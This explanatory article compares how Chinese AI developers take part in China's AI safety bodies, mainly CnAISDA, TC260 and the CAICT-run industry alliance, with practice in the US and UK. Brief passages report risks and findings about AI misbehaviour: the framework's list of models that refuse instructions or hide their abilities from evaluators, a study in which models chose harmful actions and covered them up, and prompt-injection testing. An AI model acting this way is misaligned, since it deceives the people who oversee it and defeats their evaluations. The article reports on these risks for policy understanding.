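# How Chinese AI companies take part in China's AI safety institutions, compared with the US and UK

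## The Chinese bodies involved and the ways a company can influence them

The governments of China, the United States and the United Kingdom all fund or direct research into how advanced AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The companies that build the most capable models know these systems best, and they have a stake in the research because its results may become tests they have to pass or rules they have to follow. How much they influence the research differs between the three countries. In China, the organisation that represents the country to foreign AI safety bodies has no company members. Developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu take part through other institutions, most of them little known abroad.

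### AI safety institutes and frontier risks

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or coordinates work on the risks of advanced AI. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched one, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The UK and US institutes began as new government organisations that test companies' models. Canada, France and India brought existing research institutions together under a shared mandate. China did much the same with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that has no company members and does no model testing of its own. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American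 one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A frontier risk is a severe harm that could come from the most capable ("frontier") models, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, or a system that escapes human control. Singer and colleagues separate these risks from more immediate concerns such as privacy violations, bias and AI-generated child abuse material, and note that institutes differ in which they put first. CnAISDA focuses on catastrophic risk, which is unusual among the newer institutes. Most of what Chinese regulators demand of companies in the name of AI safety does not concern catastrophic risk.

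### One word for safety and security

Part of the difficulty is that Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. In English, "safety" usually means protection from harm in general, while "security" often implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy explained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published two accounts of one meeting in spring 2026, with the heading "AI Safety Takes Center Stage" in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) and "AI Security Takes Center Stage" in *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. *Anquan* also has a political sense. In the Chinese phrase for state security, it refers to consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad, as Hellström explains in *Security*, a dictionary entry for the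 China Media Project.

A Chinese institution that does "AI safety research" may be studying how to stop chatbots from giving politically forbidden answers, defend computer systems against hackers, or keep autonomous systems under human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), covers all three. The risks it lists include models that attackers trick into producing illegal content, AI that makes cyberattacks cheaper, and models that refuse users' instructions or hide their real abilities from evaluators. It also lists the risk that foreign export controls will cut off supplies of chips and software, which few people in London or Washington would consider an AI safety issue.

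Rules on political content affect a company's daily business the most. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that names more than 30 risks. The standard covers risks familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, but also includes less familiar guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system. In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville found 31 risks in standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public AI services. Violations of "core socialist values" were at the top. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

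Observers disagree about how far the official meaning has widened. According to Colville, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thinks Chinese policy documents have begun to cover catastrophic risks. Colville is sceptical, but the documents provide some evidence for Sheehan's view. Singer and colleagues report that in July 2024 the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

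The checks that companies face have widened more slowly than the official texts. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* described regulators as still focused mainly on information security and content, and Chinese laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation. Evidence that a company supports "AI safety research" in China therefore means little unless it shows what kind of research the company supports.

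### Who answers to whom

No single Chinese agency is in charge of frontier AI risk. The table draws mainly on the description of agencies' responsibilities in Asia Society's 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The State Council is China's cabinet.

| Body | Answers to | Main aim for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council | A stronger domestic industry and wide use of AI in production |
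| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Control over online content, algorithms and data |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council, with coordination by a Party science commission | Research capacity and innovation |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission | State Council | Computing capacity, investment and use of AI across the economy |
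| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Tests and technical advice for ministry and industry |
| TC260 | Formally the national standards administration; the CAC guides its AI work | Technical standards that keep AI secure and controllable |

The CAC is the main gatekeeper for companies because developers must register generative AI services with it. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. In August 2026, an MIIT vice minister spoke of nearly 200 key AI standards meant to steer the sector's development, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). CAICT, MIIT's think tank, tests models and runs the secretariat of the main industry alliance.

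State-backed laboratories are research institutes that central or local government founded or mainly funds. The most important here are Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their staff can evaluate a frontier model, but the laboratories cannot order a company to do anything. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too. Some individuals bridge the gap. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI, and one of his vice-chairs comes from CAICT, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

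In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, proposes a simpler way to sort the agencies. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Lee puts the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and MIIT and the NDRC on the side of speed. MIIT and the NDRC carry out a national programme to push the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed political security first among six AI risks and proposed stronger Party leadership and tighter data governance, but did not call for slower development.

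This is one reading, and Lee cautions that the camps overlap in practice. MIIT co-issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the committee behind the safety framework. MIIT and nine other institutions also issued measures on AI ethics in April 2026, according to the newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The NDRC's work report that year called for faster work on a framework for controlling AI risks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The framework that TC260 wrote under CAC guidance makes promoting innovation the "first priority". Lee's division helps in guessing which arguments an agency will find persuasive, but it is a poor guide to who will win a given dispute.

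### Five channels of influence

A channel of influence is a way for a company to change a public research agenda. Five channels matter for the comparison between countries. The examples below and the developer in them, Company X, are invented.

- Seats: a place on a board, committee or working group that sets priorities. Company X's chief scientist joins a standards group and votes on its work plan.
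- Money: grants, sponsorship or donated computing power. Company X pays for a university programme on chatbot reliability, and the university shelves a project on loss of control.
- Model access: permission for outsiders to test a model earlier or more deeply than the public can. Company X opens an unreleased model to a state tester, for cybersecurity tests only.
- Drafting: writing or commenting on a standard, benchmark or plan. Company X's engineers write the first version of a chapter on AI agents.
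- Shared staff and authorship: people who work for both sides, or who publish together. A Company X researcher holds a part-time post at a state-backed laboratory and helps to write its list of priority risks.

Some of these forms of influence are easier to trace than others. TC260 publicly invited organisations to join its AI working group in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*, and jointly written papers list their authors' employers. The terms on which a company lends a model or pays for a project are often private. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, also loses much of its power to decide what outsiders test.

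### What would count as proof

A company can use all of these channels without changing anything, and it can get the research agenda it wanted without having influenced anyone. The company and the agency may both be following a signal from the Party leadership, or the company may have adjusted its goals to fit what the agency already wanted. Lee points out that violations involving politically sensitive content can jeopardise a Chinese developer's future business, which gives developers a strong reason to agree in public. Yaqiu Wang argues more broadly in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent".

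China's 2023 regulation on generative AI shows how hard it is to tell whether companies influenced a rule. The draft was restrictive, but the final version, issued that July, was milder and gave development equal weight with safety, which suited developers. Singer and colleagues connect the shift to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Companies may have pressed for the change, but the leadership may have wanted it anyway, and comparing the two versions is not enough to determine what role companies played.

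Lists of participants also do not show which clauses a company added or removed. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024 gave input to the content standards that Colville examined. He infers that the standards are probably a fair guide to what safety means in the pledge. His inference is reasonable, but the overlap shows only that the companies took part. Official accounts give even less detail. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice announcing the new framework, mentions companies among the contributors, but the only contributors it names are two state institutes.

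To prove that a company had influence, an outsider would have to trace a change in a text, test or budget to the company's input. This requires an earlier version, a later version and a record of what the company asked for in between. For example, the evidence would be strong if a draft benchmark had no tests of AI agents, Company X sent the drafters its own set, and the final version included that set. The evidence would be weaker if two universities and a ministry had also asked for agent tests, and there would be almost no evidence if all anyone knew was that Company X liked the result.

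This test is demanding and will miss some influence. A company that keeps a topic off the agenda in a private conversation, for example, leaves no altered text. Chinese bodies also publish little of the detail needed to trace changes; most of the safety test results that CAICT reports do not identify the model, according to the newsletter *ChinAI #351*. A failure to find traceable changes in China therefore does not show that companies have no influence there. Comparisons between countries need the same caution, because agencies that publish more will look more open to company influence for that reason alone.

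### Research priorities and binding rules

A company can influence research priorities, meaning which risks researchers study, which tests they build and where the money goes, or binding rules, meaning what a company must do before it can offer a product. In China it can do both through the same committee, TC260. The lawyer Liza Mark, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), described the first version of TC260's framework, issued that year, as non-binding guidance. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, observes that the CAC has not rushed to add binding law since its rules on generative AI, and has kept its influence by updating the framework yearly. However, a developer must meet the content standards and file its model with the CAC before it can legally launch the model in China.

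A new entry in the framework's list of risks might lead to some research projects and a benchmark. A changed clause in a standard that the CAC applies at filing saves or costs every developer money at once, so companies have more reason to fight over it. A company can also influence research without influencing regulation, and vice versa. One with close ties to Shanghai AI Laboratory could do a great deal to shape Chinese research on loss of control without affecting the CAC's requirements. Persuading the drafters to adopt an easier content test, likewise, would not change frontier research.

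## CnAISDA, a national network without company members

A small group of academics and former officials built CnAISDA in the fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, with little visible involvement from companies. Their main aim was to give China a counterpart to the new British and American institutes. CnAISDA writes no binding rules, so a company that influenced it would affect research and diplomacy, not the conditions for launching a product.

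### From Bletchley to Paris

Singer and colleagues report that some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, but that regulators then cared mostly about content. The Bletchley summit of November 2023 gave the scientists a model to copy. The British government invited China despite fierce opposition, and a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project. China signed the summit's declaration, which promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety.

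At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company pledges, nine months before China presented an AI safety institute of its own. China did not join the governments that agreed at the summit to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco, with ten initial members. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. Observers offered DigiChina several explanations for China's absence: slow bureaucracy in Beijing, organisers who wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials who feared founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which was right.

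The idea of a national institute came up publicly in China in June 2024, at the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. Many observers read this as a hint that an institute was coming, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer and his co-authors. The text itself gave little support for that reading. The official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The clearest reference to frontier models came in a newspaper commentary by a senior official from Jiangsu province, who called for research on "frontier safety technology".

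Several groups then tried to become the national institute. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who leads Beijing-AISI, was the most active promoter. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as a rough equivalent of an AI safety institute. DigiChina found that a website with the same Chinese name that CnAISDA later used also existed by that September, but it listed no people or organisations.

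No single Chinese body did everything that the British and American institutes did. In October 2024, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank IAPS, surveyed government-linked bodies and recommended CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, and BAAI and a Tsinghua University institute for international cooperation. A month later, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, ChinaTalk still considered it plausible that China would set up a single official body. Instead, the government backed a network that included most of the institutions on the IAPS list but not TC260, the one with the most direct bearing on company obligations.

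CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and published an account of it, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, the Tsinghua institute's dean, introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The participants listed in the account include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of mostly American developers, but no Chinese company. The account describes one speaker, Tang Jie, as a Tsinghua computer scientist, but he is also a founder of the AI company Zhipu. He spoke about definitions of human-level AI and the need for safety strategies, and nothing in the account suggests that he helped design the network.

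The founders saw companies as potential partners. The document they presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, lists companies among the groups that should work together on AI safety. One of its six proposals is for research institutions, companies and governments to share more information about safety standards, regulation and technology. Another is to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The document does not offer companies membership or describe how they would contribute.

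### Members and leaders

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, sorts the eight founding members into three types:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
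- Government think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT.

The list includes neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival, although Zeng Yi is among CnAISDA's leading experts as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Membership does not appear to have changed since. In July 2026 the Tsinghua institute published *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a notice naming the same eight institutions as initiators and no company. Both Tsinghua lists are open-ended, one ending in "etc." and the other beginning with "including", so they do not rule out other members, though it would be odd to omit a large developer such as Alibaba.

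CnAISDA announced no director at its launch. Its website named ten experts without giving their roles, and DigiChina could only guess at its leaders from the list of speakers in Paris. Three people have since been the most prominent. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson. Andrew Yao leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a computer science institute at Tsinghua, and is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Xue Lan advises the State Council. The website also features Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei, who works under Yao at Tsinghua.

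Yao and Xue were concerned about catastrophic risk well before CnAISDA existed. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. In 2021, an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Both men also signed international statements on extreme risks. Their views can explain CnAISDA's unusual focus on catastrophe without any request from companies.

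Fu's position on open models is closer to what Chinese developers want. In a newspaper article about the launch, she argued that models anyone can download may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Her argument suits DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models, and the Chinese government, which is proud of them. There is no record of either company pressing for it.

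### Representation without a testing service

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. Before it existed, a foreign institute that wanted a Chinese partner had to choose among several bodies with uncertain standing. Singer and colleagues think a single point of contact could be useful even if the network adds no new research capacity.

CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all evaluated models before they joined CnAISDA, and they still do so in their own names. Other members also publish research in their own names. In early 2025 Xu Wei and co-authors, some of them from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested 12 leading language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in high-stakes scenarios. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, according to Concordia AI. A British or American institute might commission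 a study like this, but this one is the work of the researchers and their institutions, not of CnAISDA.

CnAISDA therefore has little to offer companies and few ways to pressure them. Developers do not have to negotiate with it over access to unreleased models, and it issues no test results that could delay a launch. AI Frontiers describes it as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the Party called for in 2024. In its 2026 briefing, Asia Society still called it an "emerging technical network" and concluded that Beijing had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risk.

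Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget for CnAISDA in June 2025, and repeated the finding in their follow-up later that year. Its contact address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, which makes sense for an organisation whose audience is abroad, and many of the links did not work at the launch. The site was still online in April 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consulted it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

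Who pays for CnAISDA's activities is unknown. Members most likely cover the cost of whatever they organise, since Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran the Paris event and Tsinghua units co-hosted the 2026 session. Companies may also have sponsored an event, but neither Tsinghua account mentions sponsorship.

The name reflects the same mix of purposes. In Chinese it is a "research network" for AI "development and safety". The English name uses "association" and puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. However, the translation was not settled at the start. Tsinghua's account of the Paris launch uses both orders.

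Fu had said that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but no serving official confirmed this until July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation-driven development at the NDRC, did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Singer and colleagues had named the NDRC as a possible patron in June. Huo's statement fits their guess, but it does not show that the NDRC pays for CnAISDA or sets its agenda. If they are right, CnAISDA's patron is primarily an economic planner, not a regulator of AI services.

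### The Shanghai meetings of 2025 and 2026

Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first large public event after Paris, a three-hour plenary on development and safety. It was the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened it, and the speakers included Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered this significant because CAICT tests models and advises on policy. Concordia AI also mentions participants from industry, but names nobody from a Chinese developer among the notable participants.

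The plenary also included the release of the 2025 Commitments Framework, a revised version of the companies' voluntary safety pledge of December 2024. This release has the clearest connection to companies of any event in CnAISDA's history. The pledge came from CAICT and the industry alliance it runs, and CnAISDA provided a prominent venue for it.

The next year's meeting was smaller and private. On 18 July 2026, during the same conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening session on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. The co-hosts were three Tsinghua units and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank outside the eight founding members. The Institute for AI International Governance lists four presentations:

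| Speaker | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | Safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier AI |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | National AI capability assessment |
| Xu Wei | Tsinghua | AI safety benchmarking |
| Xu Jia | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A "maturity model" for AI safety capability |

Yao grouped the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion". The discussion afterwards covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of safety standards between countries, and the role of AI safety research institutions. More than 70 people attended. According to the notice, they came from universities, think tanks, "enterprises" and research institutions "in China and abroad", along with embassy officials and members of conference delegations from countries including the United Kingdom and the United States.

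So at least some companies attended. The notice doesn't name them or specify whether they were Chinese developers, foreign developers or other kinds of firms. All four listed presenters came from founding members.

The subjects were more technical than in Paris, and CnAISDA said afterwards that it would continue to advance research on safety evaluation and promote safety standards, aims that go beyond diplomacy. So far, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory have done the visible work.

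CnAISDA has also kept its role longer than one observer expected. In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new international organisation, which China had proposed that summer, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms in its account of Xi Jinping's speech that this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. It has 29 founding states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Two days after the organisation was founded, CnAISDA held the closed-door session, and the notice still describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutions. The new organisation may yet overshadow CnAISDA, but for now it is a body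 for states to join, while CnAISDA is a point of contact for researchers and foreign institutes.

### Why a network, and why CCID

Singer and colleagues attribute the network form to domestic politics. Several institutions had plausible claims to be China's AI safety institute, and a network let the government promote all of them instead of choosing one. It also let the government put off deciding which, if any, should test models or supervise developers. The members kept their independence and gained standing abroad. The Canadian and French institutes were precedents for this form.

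The rival bids of 2024 support this explanation, and CnAISDA's lack of staff and a budget is consistent with it. That lack also fits a simpler explanation, that a network was the quickest and cheapest way to have something to present in Paris, and both explanations may be true.

Neither explains why the network has no companies. A coalition that avoided choosing among research institutes could still have admitted developers, as the American institute's consortium did. CnAISDA's published material does not settle the question. The founders may have thought that foreign government institutes would not accept a body with company members as their counterpart, wanted to avoid choosing among developers, or considered the industry alliance sufficient. Developers had little reason to demand membership. Singer and colleagues point out that the arrangement lets China take part in international discussions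 without imposing binding frontier safety requirements that could make its companies less competitive.

CCID looks like the most out-of-place member. It had played only a small part in international AI policy before 2025 and has little specific connection to AI. It does research for the government, offers testing services to the military industry, and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or that it may be there to speak for industrial development and balance the members who care most about safety.

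The second reason seems somewhat more likely. Tsinghua, not CCID, is CnAISDA's contact point and has hosted its events. CCID's head, Zhang Li, spoke at the 2025 plenary, but CCID was neither a co-host nor a listed presenter at the 2026 session. Even if CCID is there to represent industry, it answers to MIIT, whose view of what industry needs may differ from what DeepSeek or Zhipu would ask for. The ministry is also likely to give weight to chipmakers and manufacturers as well as model developers.

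### Indirect routes for companies

The most promising indirect route for companies is through CAICT, which belongs to CnAISDA and also provides the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Yu Xiaohui has taken part in both, speaking at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025 and attending the alliance's in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. At the Paris launch, CAICT's vice president, Wei Liang, cited the companies' safety pledge as evidence that Chinese industry was taking the initiative.

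CAICT can therefore carry company views into CnAISDA, but most of the visible influence is in the other direction. IAPS describes CAICT as probably having a high degree of influence over the AI industry through the alliance. The revised pledge is consistent with that description, because its one new commitment is for companies to take part in international dialogue on AI safety, which is CnAISDA's own purpose. There is no case on record of CnAISDA adopting a position that companies first took in the alliance, which would show that companies influence CnAISDA.

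Standards work offers a second route, since Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai also help lead TC260's working group on AI. In April 2026, TC260 named the assessment of "AI security capability maturity" a priority for the year, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Three months later, Xu Jia of Zhou's laboratory presented a maturity model at CnAISDA's session. The two projects may be connected, but the only evidence so far is their similar names and the shared institution. If they are connected, companies that comment on the standard could indirectly affect work that CnAISDA shows to foreigners.

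Members also meet company staff in settings not formally connected to CnAISDA. A report from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* programme lists Zeng Yi at the head of its contributors, who include two people from Alibaba Cloud and staff from BAAI and CAICT. The list mixes programme members with people who only sent comments, so it does not show what Alibaba contributed. In July 2025, Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement in Shanghai calling for safety assurances from frontier developers and for red lines on AI behaviour. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed it, so at least one company founder shares some of their concerns. The statement came from a series of scientific dialogues separate from CnAISDA.

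Tsinghua is a further link, since many of the people who work at leading Chinese AI start-ups studied in Yao's undergraduate programme there. Yao may well listen to his former students, but outsiders cannot tell whether they discuss CnAISDA's priorities with him.

The two Tsinghua notices contain no full attendance list, minutes or record of requests from companies. The benchmarks and the maturity model from the 2026 session would be the best places to look for company influence, because developers may one day have to meet them. Comparing successive drafts with the comments companies sent in would show whether any developer had secured a change.

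## The AI Industry Alliance and the model tests run by its secretariat

Unlike CnAISDA, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) has company members, a permanent secretariat and a regular programme of model tests. CAICT, which answers to MIIT, provides the secretariat and runs the tests. Developers such as Alibaba and Baidu are members, but CAICT staff manage the alliance's daily work.

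### Founding under government supervision

The State Council published a national plan for developing AI in July 2017, and the alliance held its founding congress that October. In *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, an early presentation on behalf of CAICT and the alliance, Wang Yuntao names four government bodies that supervised the founding: the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the CAC. Wang lists two duties for the alliance, to serve enterprises better and to support government decision-making. Cheng (2017), in *China calls for AI alliance*, reported that Lin Nianxiu, an NDRC deputy director, said at the inauguration that there was an "urgent need" for companies and institutes to unite. CAICT and other institutes were to lead the new body.

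Alliances of this kind are a common tool of Chinese industrial policy. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold 2021), a CSET study, describes the usual pattern. A government sponsor sets up the alliance, funds it or supports it in other ways, and supervises its decisions. The alliance then brings companies together with universities, local governments and investors. Some cities tie subsidies to participation. In Hangzhou, companies must take part in the local technology alliance to receive certain research subsidies, and Wuhan reserves some of its AI investment subsidies for projects that involve an alliance. China had 190 AI alliances by 2019, twice as many as in 2017.

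AIIA also helps distribute public money by running national competitions, whose finalists can receive investment, tax benefits, research subsidies and office space. In 2018 iDeepWise won the medical AI competition and received 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold describe this as the state using the alliance to "pick winners". These sums are trivial for Alibaba but could decide whether a start-up survives, so small members have a reason to stay on good terms with the organisers.

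The alliance took up safety early, at first as a matter of ethics. On 31 May 2019 it published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and gave members and the public a month to comment. The draft, translated into English in New America's *Translation* (2019), asked signatories to ensure that humans could supervise AI systems and promptly take them over. It also gave the alliance the right to revise and interpret the text. New America called AIIA "pseudo-official" because of CAICT's role in founding it. The company pledges AIIA has issued since 2024 are more specific than the 2019 draft, but they come from the same secretariat.

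### Members, officers and money

AIIA had 241 members within a month of its founding and 1,439 by February 2026. They belong to three tiers: ordinary members, council members and vice-chairs. The 29 vice-chairs in 2019 included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University.

Luong and Arnold examined the alliance's membership list of March 2020. Its 567 organisations included 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. This fits the alliance's description of itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies". However, the state had a larger share of the senior positions. Nearly half of the companies that were vice-chairs were state-owned. State-owned companies and government entities together made up nearly half of all vice-chairs, compared with 19% of council members and 9% of ordinary members.

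Luong and Arnold infer from this that AIIA's activities reflect the central government's priorities, possibly more than industry's where the two differ. The inference is plausible but not conclusive. They note that state-owned companies do not follow every order from above, and a telecoms operator that sells AI services has its own commercial interests. The list also predates the boom in large language models, and membership has more than doubled since.

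Very few members on the list were developing general-purpose AI. Nearly 70% of the companies had several lines of business, and among the 158 that did only AI, about 2% worked mainly on general-purpose tools and frameworks. The others sold business software, data services, service robots or facial recognition. The range widened further in 2025, when AIIA formed working groups for agriculture, smart ports and providers of AI applications, bringing the total to 45, according to SESEC. Companies that train frontier models are a small minority in the alliance, and most of the other members have little reason to care about tests for loss of control.

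The most visible officers also come from outside those developers. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, is AIIA's secretary-general. Wei Kai of CAICT heads the alliance's general group and presented its annual report in February 2026. He is also secretary-general of MIIT's committee for AI standards. In 2025 the alliance set up a Strategic Committee, chaired by Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT. One of its vice-chairs, Gao Tongqing, comes from China Mobile, a state-owned operator.

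MIIT officials use the alliance's plenary meetings to present the ministry's agenda. In February 2026 Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of its science and technology department, listed four priorities. Manufacturing was the main arena for AI, and safety came under the fourth, as better security tools and stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu's plans for the alliance that year also included stronger "self-discipline", along with a national platform for testing and validation. In April Du Guangda, another deputy head of the department, gave the keynote at the next plenary, in Wuhan, and also put manufacturing first. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) describes the alliance as a "critical link between industry and MIIT".

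Luong and Arnold wrote in 2021 that the alliance received financial support from the government. CAICT presumably also bears part of the cost through its staff. It is unclear how much large companies contribute, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies gain influence through funding.

### How CAICT tests models

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare different models. According to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), CAICT started the benchmark through AIIA with more than 30 organisations, and it has over a million test items. It uses more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The items cover more than 30 types of safety problem under three headings: legal and regulatory red lines,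 data security, and social ethics.

CAICT does not specify which of the 30 organisations wrote which questions, or whether a developer ever had one added or removed. It also complains in its report that the industry does too little to build safety benchmarks together. It says that leading companies have not taken charge of a common effort that smaller ones could join, and that results from different testers are hard to compare because there is no agreement on methods, data or measures. The complaint is about the industry as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies control the tests, since CAICT would be unlikely to make it if Alibaba and Baidu had been eager to help write its benchmark.

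Companies enter the tests voluntarily. In early 2026 CAICT invited them to register models and products for the year's first round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Testing was to take place in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. The round had five categories:

- the safety of models themselves, including coding models;
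- platforms for developing models;
- applications, such as the AI functions of smartphones;
- AI tools that do security work, such as automated agents;
- infrastructure, with a test of how autonomously AI writes code.

A certificate may help a company win customers, but it does not replace the filing with the CAC. Developers that expect a poor result can stay out of voluntary test rounds, so the results of those rounds probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is.

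The connection with AIIA seems to have kept the programme going. In 2025 Jeffrey Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated, for *Abandoned?* in his newsletter, ChinAI. The benchmark group SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety test in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University had not updated theirs since December 2023, but CAICT was still publishing results every quarter. Ding later said one reason was CAICT's work with the alliance, which brings in companies.

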